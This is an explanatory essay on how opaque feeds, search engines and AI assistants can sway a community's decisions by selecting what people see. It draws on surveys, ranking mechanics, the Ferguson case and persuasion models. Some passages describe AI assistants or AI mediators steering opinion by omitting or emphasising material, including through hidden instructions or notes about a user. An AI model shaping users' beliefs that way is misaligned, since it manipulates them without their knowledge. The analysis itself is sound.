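# How opaque AI systems can influence a community's decisions by choosing what people see

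## The claim and the argument for it

An information filter is any system that determines which items reach a person, in what order and in what form. The main kinds today are social media feeds, search engines and AI assistants. Scholars of law, politics and computing have asked whether a filter whose workings users cannot inspect could change what a city or nation decides, even if every item it shows is true. Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain presented the best-known version of this worry in 2014, as a thought experiment in his New Republic article *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*.

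Zittrain imagines a close election in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, privately prefers one candidate. Facebook shows a voting reminder to tens of millions of users but leaves it out of the feeds of people who would probably vote for the other side, which it can predict from the pages they have "liked". Turnout rises only among the favoured candidate's supporters, and this changes the result. Zittrain had some reason to think that reminders work. Researchers credited one that Facebook ran in 2010 with about 340,000 extra votes, and George W. Bush had won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

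Nothing in this story is false. The reminder is accurate, and nobody's opinion of either candidate has to move. The users with the best grounds for complaint are the ones who received nothing, and they have nothing to notice. Zittrain contrasts this with Google's protest in January 2012 against an anti-piracy bill, when the company blacked out the logo on its home page. Everyone could see the blackout, and anyone who resented it could go elsewhere. Feeds and search results, he writes, "have no baseline": there is no standard version against which a user could hold up her own. (Nobody *among the users* can tell, one should add. The engineers who wrote the rule would know, and a researcher who compared the feeds of Republicans and Democrats might find out.)

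Zittrain calls the practice digital gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to suit a party. In a *Harvard Law Review* article quoted in Paste's *Digital Gerrymandering and the Dangerous Influence of the Internet on Politics*, he defines it as selective presentation by an intermediary "to meet its agenda rather than to serve its users". This definition assumes an agenda, but the more general claim also covers cases in which nobody has one, and much of the subject's difficulty comes from those cases.

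### Three kinds of filter

Filters exist because nobody can read everything. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, draws on the economist Herbert Simon's point that information uses up attention, so abundant information makes attention scarce. Some selection is therefore necessary, and any selection favours certain items over others. Zittrain told a reporter that "there's no such thing as a neutral News Feed" (Nextgov, *How Facebook Could Tilt the 2016 Election*, 2016).

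A feed is a stream of posts that users see without asking for anything in particular. The oldest design shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Most large platforms now run an algorithmic feed, which scores each post by how likely the user is to watch it, click on it or reply to it, and puts the highest-scoring posts on top. A search engine responds to a question with a ranked list of pages, and users can still scroll down to the low-ranked ones. An AI assistant is a conversational system built on a large language model, a program that generates text. It also responds to questions, but it writes its own answer, often after searching the web. The user reads that answer instead of a list and can't see what the assistant left out.

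### The argument in five premises

The claim becomes easier to test as an argument with separate steps.

1. Much of a community gets the information that bears on its decisions through a few information filters.
2. What a filter shows, and what it leaves out, changes what some individuals believe or do.
3. Those individual changes can add up to a different collective decision, whether an election, a referendum, a public consultation or a shared pattern of behaviour.
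4. The people affected cannot see the selection.
5. Something directs the selection: an owner, a state, an outsider or a training objective.

Therefore such a system can change what a community decides without the community's knowledge.

Since the conclusion concerns what *can* happen, premises 2 and 3 need only hold for some people under some conditions. A reminder that moves a few voters in every thousand can decide a close contest if it reaches a great many of them. However, changing individual choices does not always change the total. A filter that pushes as many people one way as the other may change thousands of minds and leave the count the same. Small pushes can also grow in some settings. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that sits between the users of a social network and alters the opinions they express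 and perceive. In its simulations, the network can amplify the system's bias and shift collective opinion in the same direction.

Premise 5 addresses the cancelling problem, because small pushes add up when they share a direction. In Zittrain's story the direction comes from an owner. It may also come from a developer under a state's influence. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Outsiders can also create a direction by working out what a ranking rewards and supplying plenty of it. Finally, the direction may come from a training objective, the score that engineers set a machine-learning system to maximise, without anybody wanting a political result. Most platforms rank by predicted engagement, as the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains, and studies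 suggest that negative and divisive material is among the most engaging. A party that publishes such material would then gain from the ranking even if no engineer had thought about that party.

Premise 4 concerns opacity, which comes in several kinds. Opacity keeps people from correcting a filter's effect, but it does not make the effect larger. Without opacity, a filter could still swing a decision, but people would know and could discount what they saw, switch to a rival or demand a law.

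All five premises have to be true of the same filter and the same community. The argument is easy to build from evidence about different cases, such as Facebook's reach, an effect size from a laboratory study of search results, and the margin in Florida. Each premise is then plausible on its own, but the combined evidence shows much less about any real system.

### Possible, accidental or deliberate

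The claim that opaque filters influence a community's decisions can mean that a filter could change a decision, that a filter has changed one by accident, as a by-product of a ranking engineers designed for other ends, or that somebody has used a filter to change one on purpose. People who argue about the subject often confuse these three claims. One side offers evidence that such influence is possible as though it documented an actual case, and the other replies that nobody has proved a case, as though that settled whether the influence is possible.

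Showing that this influence is possible requires evidence of a mechanism that works at a realistic scale, but not an example from an actual election. That evidence would consist of randomised experiments in which changing what people see alters their beliefs or behaviour, a model of how those changes combine, and some assurance that people do not notice. The claim would be in doubt if careful experiments kept finding no effect, or if the effects reliably disappeared when combined across the community.

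An accidental change is harder to establish, because the claim is that a particular decision, here the referendum, would have gone the other way if the filter had selected differently. An investigator has to name a baseline for comparison, such as a chronological feed, since nobody could have used "no filter at all". She then needs records of what people actually saw rather than what was available, an estimate of how far that exposure moved them, and a margin small enough for the total effect to cover. Correlations can't show what a ranking did to a vote. For example, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 articles, in work described by the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, and found that use of social media and the internet generally goes with more exposure to misinformation, less trust in institutions and growing polarisation, but also with more political knowledge and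 participation.

Showing that someone did it deliberately requires all of that evidence, plus evidence of intention. Ranking data cannot establish intention, because a training objective and a partisan engineer may produce the same skew. Internal messages, instructions to staff, testimony or a dated change in the code might establish it. An incriminating memo proves an attempt, but the attempt may have failed, so the other evidence is still necessary.

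Opacity makes both historical claims harder to prove. The lack of a proven case is therefore weaker evidence of innocence than it would be for ballot-stuffing, which leaves ballots behind. But it is not evidence of guilt either. If someone treats every missing trace as a sign of concealment, no finding could count against their belief.

### How many people rely on which filters

Premise 1 can largely be checked by counting, and surveys from 2026 establish much of it. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, ran the broadest, polling about 97,500 people in 48 markets for its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). Social media and video networks, where people mostly encounter feeds, became the most widely used source of news for the first time, narrowly ahead of television and of news organisations' own sites and apps. They are the main source for 30%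 of respondents, up from 22% five years earlier. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) compares the online routes to news in a single poll of 1,690 adults in the United States.

| Route to news | 48 markets, share using it for news (Reuters Institute) | US adults, at least sometimes (Verasight) |
|---|---|---|
| Social media (with video networks in the 48 markets) | 54% | 75% |
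| News sites and apps | 51% | 76% |
| Television | 52% | not in the comparison |
| Search engines | not in the comparison | 75% |
| AI assistants | 10% | 19% |

A few companies also own the main filters. Across the 48 markets, 43% of respondents use Facebook for news, 34% YouTube, 26% Instagram and 20% TikTok. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Google owns YouTube and the assistant Gemini, and runs the dominant search engine. This concentration directly affects publishers. Reach, a British newspaper group, told investors that visits from Google Discover, a personalised feed on mobile phones, had fallen by 46% in half a year as Google prioritised other material.

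Where people get their news varies widely by country, though. Social media and video networks are the main source of news for 48% of Indonesians and 18% of Germans, so an argument about a particular country should use that country's figures. Age matters as much. Among people aged 18 to 24 worldwide, 52% name social media, video networks or AI chatbots as their main source. Matsa (2026) reports in *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* that 39% of US adults under 30 regularly get news on TikTok, up from 9% in 2020.

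People use search differently from feeds, often to follow up on a story. In December 2025, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked Americans where they turn first for more information when news breaks. About 36% named their preferred news organisation, down from 54% on a similar question in 2018, while 28% named a search engine and 19% social media. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) describes a later Pew survey, which found that seven in ten adults get news from search at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or to check whether it is true. So a person who doubts something in her feed will quite likely check it with a search engine, which also filters what she sees and may have the same owner as the feed.

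The main weakness of premise 1 is that people can use a filter without depending on it. Much of what people read on social media comes from established news organisations, and most people have several sources, so they may see an item elsewhere if one filter withholds it. Some people will still miss it. The Reuters Institute finds that 12% of respondents now get news only from social media and video networks, twice the share in 2020, and that most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok generally see news there only while online for other reasons. People who come across news by chance are unlikely to look for a story they weren't shown. Twelve per cent is far more than the margin in many elections, though people with so little interest in news may also be less likely to vote.

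The premise is, for now, much weaker for AI assistants. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year before; 65% never did, and 1% preferred them. The Reuters Institute saw no growth in the United States, but it polled earlier in the year and asked about weekly use. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that about half of American adults use chatbots, but only 8% were using them for information on the 2026 midterm elections a few weeks before the vote. People who do use assistants for news tend to be enthusiasts with many other sources, so they are among the least dependent audiences. The 10% in the worldwide survey covers only standalone chatbots, and so leaves out the AI-written summaries that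 search engines now put above some of their results.

Small shares can matter more where other information is scarce. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his whole ballot with ChatGPT. Several other voters told NPR that they use chatbots for minor races that the press barely covers. When Johnson raised immigration in the Senate race, the assistant listed positions that the sitting senator had taken. It offered little about her challenger, explaining that it had found less detailed material and did not want to guess. The answer was scrupulous, but it left Johnson with much more information about one candidate than the other, and he had no independent way of knowing how the assistant had searched or what it had passed over. The researcher Rafael Batista pointed out to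 NPR that AI companies do not disclose how their models choose sources.

### Older gatekeepers

The worry is older than the software. In the 1870s Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company, exclusively carried the reports of the Associated Press, on which many newspapers relied. Both companies wanted the Republican Rutherford B. Hayes to win the presidential election of 1876. The legal scholar Tim Wu, in a passage reprinted by the blog Dialogic (2013), describes the agency running story after story on Hayes's honesty. History News Network recounts how Western Union, which kept copies of the telegrams it handled, leaked one to the pro-Hayes *New York Times* to keep Hayes from conceding. The agency meanwhile cultivated an air of objectivity and stayed out of public view, according to Blevins in *News Over the Wires*, a set of notes on the historian Menahem Blondheim's work. The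 case combined concentration, slant and concealment, and the intention is well documented, but it is probably impossible to establish whether the coverage decided an election that Hayes won by a single electoral vote. Blondheim's *Rehearsal for media regulation* traces Congress's struggle with the telegraph-news monopoly from 1866 to 1900. American broadcasters later accepted a duty of evenhandedness in return for their licences, and critics in the 1970s and 1980s worried that there were only three national networks, all rather similar. Zittrain told Nextgov that this fear had come to little once cable arrived but might deserve reconsideration. Americans are now more suspicious of social media companies than of news outlets. About seven in ten think social media companies have too much political power, and 55% think so of news outlets, as St. Aubin (2026) reports in *Majority of Americans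 Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much*. The biggest change is that readers no longer all see the same selection of news. An editor in 1876 chose one front page for the whole town, and a Democrat could buy the paper, see the slant and object to it. A personalised filter makes a separate selection for each reader, with no editor looking at the individual choices, so two neighbours would have to look at each other's phones to compare what they had missed.

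## Withholding and emphasis: how a system decides what people see

A newspaper editor in 1876 and a personalised feed today both influence readers by withholding some items and emphasising others. Withholding means keeping an item from people who would otherwise have seen it, by removing it, ranking it too low for them to reach, or leaving it out of an answer. Emphasis means making people more likely to notice or remember an item, through its position, repetition, length or wording. The two usually occur together because screen space is limited, so moving one item up pushes another down.

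Withholding and emphasis don't require anyone to lie, that is, to assert something they believe is false. A reader can in principle catch a lie by checking the statement, but when a system withholds something, everything it does show may be accurate. Withholding overlaps more with censorship, since a government that has a post deleted withholds it from everyone. Most withholding is milder, and the post stays on the site where anyone who searches for it can find it. This changes the post's exposure, meaning whether people actually see it, but not its availability.

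Ordinary editing is harder to distinguish from what an opaque system does, because editors also withhold and emphasise. Mark Frary, writing for *Index on Censorship* in 2015, suggested that readers can at least imagine how a commissioning editor thinks, while the ranking at Facebook and Google is opaque. But imagining an editor's thoughts does little to protect readers. The sociologist Tufekci offers a better distinction in *How News Flows on Social Media*. When Turkish television networks ignored the Gezi Park protests of 2013, people marched to the stations and demanded coverage. Everyone could see what the editors had done, as with the front page of 1876, but users of a personalised feed cannot see what the system has done.

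### Choosing a baseline

The word "otherwise" is essential to the definition of withholding. Every filter has to leave most things out, so a complaint that a system left something out applies equally to all filters. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, found the corresponding problem in policy papers and draft American laws, where several definitions of "amplifying" a post, read closely, mean only showing it.

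A claim of withholding therefore needs a baseline, a stated alternative way of selecting items. Amplification is the extra exposure that an item gets compared with the baseline. Twitter made one such comparison possible in 2016, when it introduced an algorithmic timeline but kept 1% of its users on the chronological one. Researchers could then calculate a ratio:

amplification ratio = share of the algorithmic group that saw the posts ÷ share of the chronological group that saw them

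If 6% of the first group and 4% of the second saw a set of posts, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio below 1 means that the feed, on balance, withheld the posts. The overall ratio can hide differences between groups of users. Suppose a chronological feed would show a voting reminder to 10% of each of two equally large parties, and a filter shows it to 20% of one party and to nobody in the other. The overall ratio is 1, although it is 2 for one party and 0 for the other. Anyone looking for the kind of selection that Zittrain imagined therefore has to calculate the ratio separately for each party. The ratio also misses emphasis, because it counts only how many people saw an item and not how high up or how often they saw it.

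Chronological feeds are the usual baseline for measuring amplification because they depend on the user's own choice of whom to follow, but they are not neutral. Stray and colleagues point out that they have no defence against spam and favour accounts that post frequently, and that on YouTube a list of every new video in order of upload would be useless. A random selection of posts is an even stranger baseline. It would almost never include a notice about one town's council among the millions of posts on a large platform, so any feed that showed the notice to the town's residents would count as amplifying it enormously. Daphne Keller, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents*, uses a platform's basic hosting and transmission as the baseline, and by that standard every ranked feed amplifies something.

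One could also compare a feed with what its users say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with both a chronological timeline and a timeline of tweets that users said they valued. Twitter's ranking amplified political tweets that were hostile to one side or the other, relative to the chronological timeline. It also showed more hostility than the timeline of valued tweets, but nearly all of the excess was hostility towards the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common in both, so the second comparison gives little support to a user who complains that the feed shows her too many of them, since users like her say they value those tweets.

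Ranking also changes the baseline. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking what spreads, which gradually changes the information available to everyone. For example, when Facebook reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers turned to sensational posts about crime, according to Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*. Those crime posts then appear in chronological feeds as well. Users also tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. A comparison made on a single day misses both effects, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may understate ranking's long-term effects. Stray and colleagues conclude that no single baseline is correct and recommend using several, which seems right, provided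 that people who make claims about amplification say which one they used.

### A feed, step by step

What people call "the algorithm" is several systems in a row, and a post can drop out at any of them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm*, Lum and Lazovich say some of the confusion about amplification comes from not specifying which of these systems "the algorithm" means. Engineers' own accounts of two large feeds agree on the main stages. X (2026) documents the "For You" feed on the former Twitter, and *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Instagram's feed.

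The system begins by gathering candidate posts. On X these are recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts by strangers that a model retrieves from the whole platform because they match her past activity. The system then discards duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, and anything from accounts she has blocked or containing words she has muted. Most of the posts a user never sees drop out at this point. Instagram's late ranking stage gives final scores to only a few hundred candidates per request. Users control some of this selection through whom they follow and block, and the company's engineers control the rest.

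Next, a model predicts how the user would react to each candidate post. X's model estimates the probability of fifteen reactions, including liking, replying, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. It learns from what people did before, without engineers telling it which subjects are dull. If people care about a subject such as council budgets but don't react in any way the system counts, posts about it will get low predictions.

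The system combines these predictions into one score by multiplying each probability by a weight and adding the results. Reactions such as blocking carry negative weights. Company policy affects the score most directly through these weights, because somebody has to decide how many likes a reply is worth. Messing noted in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that replies counted for far more than likes in the code Twitter released in 2023. Instagram tunes its weights by running live experiments to see which settings do best on a few headline measures.

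Engineers can then adjust the score with further rules. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and separately adjusts the scores of posts from strangers. Instagram has terms that promote some posts and demote others. Chen and colleagues mention a practical advantage of this method: adding a term is only a configuration change, which engineers can ship in hours and reverse just as fast. The system then sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones. On X, a final filter removes spam and violent material.

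An invented example shows how much the later stages matter. Suppose that three posts about a new town hall compete for a resident's attention: the council's report on the cost, an angry post about the project, and a notice of a public meeting. The feed uses only two predictions, and a reply counts for ten likes:

score = P(like) + 10 × P(reply)

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score | Score with a hidden multiplier of 0.25 on the angry post |
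|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry post | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.085 |
| Meeting notice | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Cost report | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The angry post ranks first by a wide margin because of the weight on replies, although it is the post the resident is least likely to "like". Any weight above 1 puts it ahead of the meeting notice, so a weight of 2 would produce the same order as 10. If somebody then multiplies the angry post's score by 0.25, it drops from first to last. If the resident usually stops after two posts, she never sees it. The two posts she does see are accurate and relevant, and nothing on her screen shows that there was a third or that its score had changed.

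Whether the multiplier withheld the angry post depends on the baseline. It moved the post down two places from its position under the unadjusted score, but a ranking by likes alone would also have put the meeting notice first, the cost report second and the angry post third. An engineer could describe the multiplier as suppressing a critic of the council or as correcting a formula that gave quarrels too much weight, and either description would fit the arithmetic.

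The woman who wrote the angry post can notice a restriction more easily than its readers can, because she can see her audience shrink. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X now lets users check their own content for restrictions. This doesn't help the resident, who has no reason to check a post she never saw.

At least one real platform has reportedly used a hidden multiplier. In February 2023, according to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, Twitter began multiplying the scores of its owner's tweets by 1,000 after his tweet about the Super Bowl drew less engagement than President Biden's. Musk called the article "bogus", Fortune (2023) reported, but data that a Queensland researcher collected from Twitter appeared to support it, according to Nickels (2023), in *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm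 inflated reach*. A factor of 0.25 on posts about one town hall would be far harder to detect than a factor of 1,000 on one of the most famous accounts in the world.

### An assistant's answer, step by step

An AI assistant also works in stages, but they are less orderly than a feed's, and more parties influence them. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) stresses that an assistant's behaviour depends on much more than its language model. The model operates within what engineers call a harness: instructions, tools such as web search, safety rules, and notes about the user from earlier conversations.

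| Stage | What can drop out | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Places, languages and events about which the model read little | The developer, and publishers who allow or refuse the use of their text |
| Refusal rules | Whole topics | The developer, sometimes under a state's orders |
| Hidden instructions | Topics, sources or viewpoints | The developer, or a business that builds its product on the model |
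| Stored memory of the user | Material that does not fit her recorded tastes | The user in part, and the software that decides what to record |
| Retrieval | Pages that the search tool does not return | The search provider, and publishers who tailor pages to it |
| Choice of sources | Pages that the search returned but the model ignored | The model's training, the instructions and the stored memory |
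| Summarising | Figures, caveats and dissent inside the pages used | The model's training, limits on length, and the wording of the question |

Suppose the same resident asks an assistant what is happening with the new town hall. The search tool returns six pages, with the cost report in fifth place, and the model uses only the first three. Its answer correctly gives the architect, the opening date and the time of the public meeting, but leaves out the cost. Or the model might cite the report and say that the council has published its costings, but omit the report's main finding, that they have doubled.

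Some of these omissions are easier to notice than others. A user who asks DeepSeek about Tiananmen Square and is refused at least learns that there is something it will not discuss. Omissions caused by hidden instructions or stored memory are the hardest to notice. Commercial assistants offer some memory settings, but Hagar notes that they do not often give users full control over the underlying system or a full view of it. He ran an experiment on open software that let him vary one component at a time, and found that short notes about a user changed which sources the models cited even when the search results were identical. A user could not have told from the answer alone whether the search had missed a source or the model had left it out because of a note about her politics.

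A list of links shows people more of what is available than a single written answer does. If the resident had used an ordinary search engine, she would have seen ten titles, and even if she opened only the top one, she might have learned from the fifth that a cost report existed. Search engines also hide plenty, since few people look beyond the first page, but the other results on that page are visible. The model merges its sources into continuous prose that reads as complete whether or not anything is missing. Emphasis is also harder to see in an answer, because it depends partly on which facts get a full sentence and which get a subordinate clause, whereas in a list it is mostly a matter of rank.

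The user has some defences. She can open the cited pages or ask a follow-up question about the cost, which a feed doesn't allow. But she has to suspect the gap before she can ask about it, and the reply comes through the same stages as the first answer. An assistant can also disclose gaps, as ChatGPT did when it told the West Virginia voter that it had found little detail on one candidate. Comparing answers with a neighbour is of limited use because language models vary their answers from one run to the next, so different answers don't necessarily show that the system treats the two people differently.

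### Spam, health claims and Ferguson

Removing spam counts as withholding when the baseline is a chronological feed, because the filter hides many posts that people would otherwise have seen. The definition includes posts that nobody misses, which is a reason not to treat the word as an accusation. If the baseline is instead what users say they want, most spam would not have reached them anyway, and the filter withholds only the posts it removes by mistake. These could easily include a meeting notice that a residents' association pastes into thirty neighbourhood groups.

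The demotion of false health claims is more contentious. It withholds posts compared with the platform's previous ranking, but it does not delete them, and anyone who searches can still find them. Withholding false claims can leave people better informed, but somebody has to decide which posts are false. Stray and colleagues observe that a category like "health misinformation" is hard to define precisely, and that measuring its amplification would first require classifying every item on the platform. The multiplier demotes posts classified as false whether or not the classification is right. A platform can, however, publish a rule against false health claims and tell authors when it applies. The posts would still reach fewer people, but the public would know about the policy and could argue with it.

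The best-known dispute about withholding by a feed concerns the protests in Ferguson, Missouri. On 9 August 2014 a police officer there shot and killed Michael Brown, a Black teenager. On the evening of 13 August, as police in armoured vehicles faced the protesters, Tufekci found her Twitter feed, then still chronological, full of Ferguson. Her Facebook feed had nothing on it and was full of the Ice Bucket Challenge, in which people poured cold water over themselves for a charity that fights the disease ALS. She suspected that her Facebook friends were simply not discussing Ferguson, so she tried to switch Facebook to chronological order, and found that some of them were. By the next morning Ferguson dominated her algorithmic feed too, including posts that seemed to date from the night before, as she wrote in a post quoted in The New Atlantis' *Net neutrality not an issue for you?*

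Her check is the most useful evidence in the case because it compares two ways of ordering the same friends' posts for the same person. By that comparison, Facebook withheld the story from her for one night. But the check covered only one user on one night, and Facebook kept switching her back to the algorithmic feed while she looked.

The wider figures are harder to interpret. Digiday's *Why Facebook is for ice buckets, Twitter is for Ferguson* reported that the average Ferguson story drew 256 referrals from Facebook and the average ice bucket story 2,106, while Twitter carried 3.6 million tweets about Ferguson and 2.3 million about ice buckets. Zuckerman (2014), in *Self-segregation on social networks and the implications for the Ferguson, MO story*, pointed out that there were about eight times as many Ferguson stories, so Facebook favoured ice buckets eight to one per story but gave the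 two subjects roughly equal totals. Zuckerman also treats a referral as an appearance on a user's screen, but the word normally means a visit that one site sends to another. If these were visits, the figures reflect both what Facebook showed people and what they chose to open.

Twitter is a poor baseline for Facebook because people used the two differently. Facebook linked friends, with a median of about 200 per user, and Zuckerman cites an estimate that three-quarters of white Americans had entirely white social networks. He also cites a survey in which people were half as likely to raise a controversial subject on social media as face to face. If someone's friends never posted about Ferguson, the ranking withheld nothing, because a chronological feed would have had no such posts to show either. The Pew Research Center likewise attributed the contrast to the interaction between the platforms'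 designs and users' behaviour.

Tufekci explains how ranking can still deepen such a silence. Facebook's main signal was the "Like" button, and few people will click "Like" on news of a teenager's death. Fewer clicks meant a lower rank, so fewer people saw the story and could react to it, which lowered its rank again. She does not believe that anyone at Facebook set out to bury the protests, and thinks the programmers' own sympathies made no difference. An internal document that Facebook released in 2016 confirmed that ice bucket posts had overwhelmed the news feed while Ferguson trailed, but that alone does not show how much of the difference was due to the ranking and how much to users. Facebook responded to the criticism. According to a Guardian report relayed by Reason, complaints about missing Ferguson news helped persuade the company that human editors were better than its algorithm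 at choosing stories for the site's list of trending topics. Facebook also began to take account of how long people lingered over a story in the feed, and in 2016 it added buttons for "sad" and "angry".

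## How true statements can mislead when someone else chooses them

A Facebook user whose feed was full of Ice Bucket Challenge videos on the night of the Ferguson protests saw nothing false, but she could easily have thought it had been a quiet day. People draw conclusions from a set of items as well as from each item, and their conclusions about the set depend on what they assume about how it was put together. A filter can make that assumption wrong even when every item is true.

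### Three studies out of six

Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a flood barrier, and six independent studies have examined whether the plan is sound. Three favour the plan and three oppose it. Each study had a two in three chance of being right, whether or not the plan is sound. A resident starts at even odds and follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. She doubles her odds that the plan is sound for each favourable study she sees and halves them for each unfavourable one.

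All six studies: 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1, which is odds of 1 to 1, or 50%

The three favourable studies only: 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which is odds of 8 to 1, or 89%

The second calculation is correct if the three studies are typical of the research, but the resident is wrong to assume that they are. If she knew that six studies existed and that the filter showed only the favourable ones, she could work out that the other three went against the plan and return to 50% without reading them. She needs to know the total because her screen would show the same three favourable studies whether there were four studies in all, which would justify 80%, five, which would justify 67%, or nine, which would justify only 11%.

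Many people don't correct for this selection even when they could. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) found that a substantial fraction of participants in his experiments treated the average of the information they saw as the average of all the information. In a 2017 draft, Enke reported that some participants corrected fully for selection while many others ignored it completely. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game where players could learn from other people's results.

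### When the audience knows the rule

Selection can also influence people who make no mistakes. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a sender who chooses a rule for producing reports and a receiver who knows the rule, knows the sender's motive and updates her beliefs correctly. In the paper's example, a prosecutor decides how to investigate a case and a judge decides whether to convict. The same numbers apply to the flood barrier.

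The plan is sound with probability 0.3, and residents support it if they think the probability is 0.5 or more. With no reports, they never support it. If the system always revealed the truth, they would support it 30% of the time. Suppose instead that the system reports favourably whenever the plan is sound, and also 3/7 of the time when it is not:

P(favourable report) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

P(sound, given a favourable report) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

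After a favourable report, residents believe the plan has exactly a 50% chance of being sound, which is just enough for them to support it. They now support plans 60% of the time, up from never, and they know that half of the plans they support are unsound. After an unfavourable report, they know the plan is certainly unsound, but the system loses no support because they would have opposed the plan anyway. The system can't be any more lenient. If it approved half of all unsound plans, residents would believe a favourably reported plan had only a 46% chance of being sound, and they would stop supporting any plans.

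The residents' average belief is still the 0.3 they started with, because their belief is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no rule can change this average when the receiver updates correctly. The system gains because support is a yes-or-no choice with a threshold. It raises residents' belief to the threshold in some cases and lowers it in others, where they would have said no anyway.

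In the model, the prosecutor has to report the outcome of his investigation honestly, and he gains his advantage by choosing what to investigate. The equivalent for the flood barrier is choosing a lenient test, which every sound plan passes along with three in seven unsound ones. Someone can then truthfully report that an unsound plan passed the test, though it would be a lie to report that the plan was sound.

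Knowing the rule gives residents some protection. With no reports, they reject every plan and are right 70% of the time. Under the lenient test, they support all the sound plans and reject four in seven of the unsound ones, which also makes them right 70% of the time, so the reports leave their accuracy unchanged. If the system hides its rule, residents lose this protection. If they wrongly believed that only sound plans pass, the system could pass every plan, win their support every time and leave them right only 30% of the time. If they completely distrusted the hidden rule, they would ignore the reports and reject every plan. An opaque system's power in this model therefore depends on how much people trust it.

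### Why silence should count as bad news

An older argument in economics implies that withholding information shouldn't work. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that might hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number, but he can be vague or say nothing. If he says nothing, a buyer reasons that a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three", so she concludes that the box is empty. If he says "at least six", she concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The buyer will only pay for the lowest number consistent with his words, so he does best to state the exact number. Economists call this unravelling.

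Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who may conceal any of his data about a product but may not misreport them. If buyer and salesman each respond sensibly to the other, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. By the same logic, residents who see three favourable studies should assume the worst about any they were not shown, so a filter would gain nothing by hiding them.

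The argument is sound, but it needs several conditions, which a box of apples meets much better than an opaque filter does.

| Condition | Seller of apples | Opaque filter |
|---|---|---|
| The audience can tell that something is missing | The seller has not given an exact number | Every feed and answer leaves out nearly everything, so a gap looks normal |
| The audience knows what the sender wants | Sellers want a high price | Users may not know whether the filter favours a side, or which one |
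| The audience knows that the sender has the information | The seller knows what is in the box | An assistant may simply not have found the study |
| Statements are true and cheap to check | Anyone can count apples | Users can open a cited page, but checking a long answer claim by claim takes work |
| The audience can take in all the information | It is one number | Users see a few posts or one answer |

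Because the system is opaque, users don't know what it left out, which side it favors or what information it had. A resident who assumed the worst about every omission wouldn't know what the worst was, since the missing studies could support either side. A warning that the assistant favors one side would help her guess which side they support, but it wouldn't tell her what the assistant had left out.

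Hummel, Morgan and Stocken argue in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* that unravelling fails when the audience can't tell whether the sender is informed. Someone who knows nothing and someone who is hiding bad news can both stay silent, so silence no longer reveals that bad news is being hidden. The West Virginia voter faced this problem when ChatGPT told him it had found little about the Senate challenger.

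Limited attention would remain a problem even if a company published all its code. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman shows the most favourable items, and the buyer, who expects this, assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one she has seen. Suppose the resident knows that there are six studies of the barrier, has time for three, and knows that the filter picks favourable ones first. From three favourable studies she can conclude only that at least three of the six were favourable. That happens about 90% of the time if the plan is sound and 32% of the time if it isn't, so her odds that the plan is sound become about 2.8 to 1, or 74%. A resident who took the three studies as typical would reach 89%, while all six would justify only 50%. Over many such plans her estimates would be right on average, but on this one the filter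 has misled her even though she reasoned correctly.

People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. They revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback. Buyers of apples get that feedback when they open the box, but users of a feed may never find out what it withheld.

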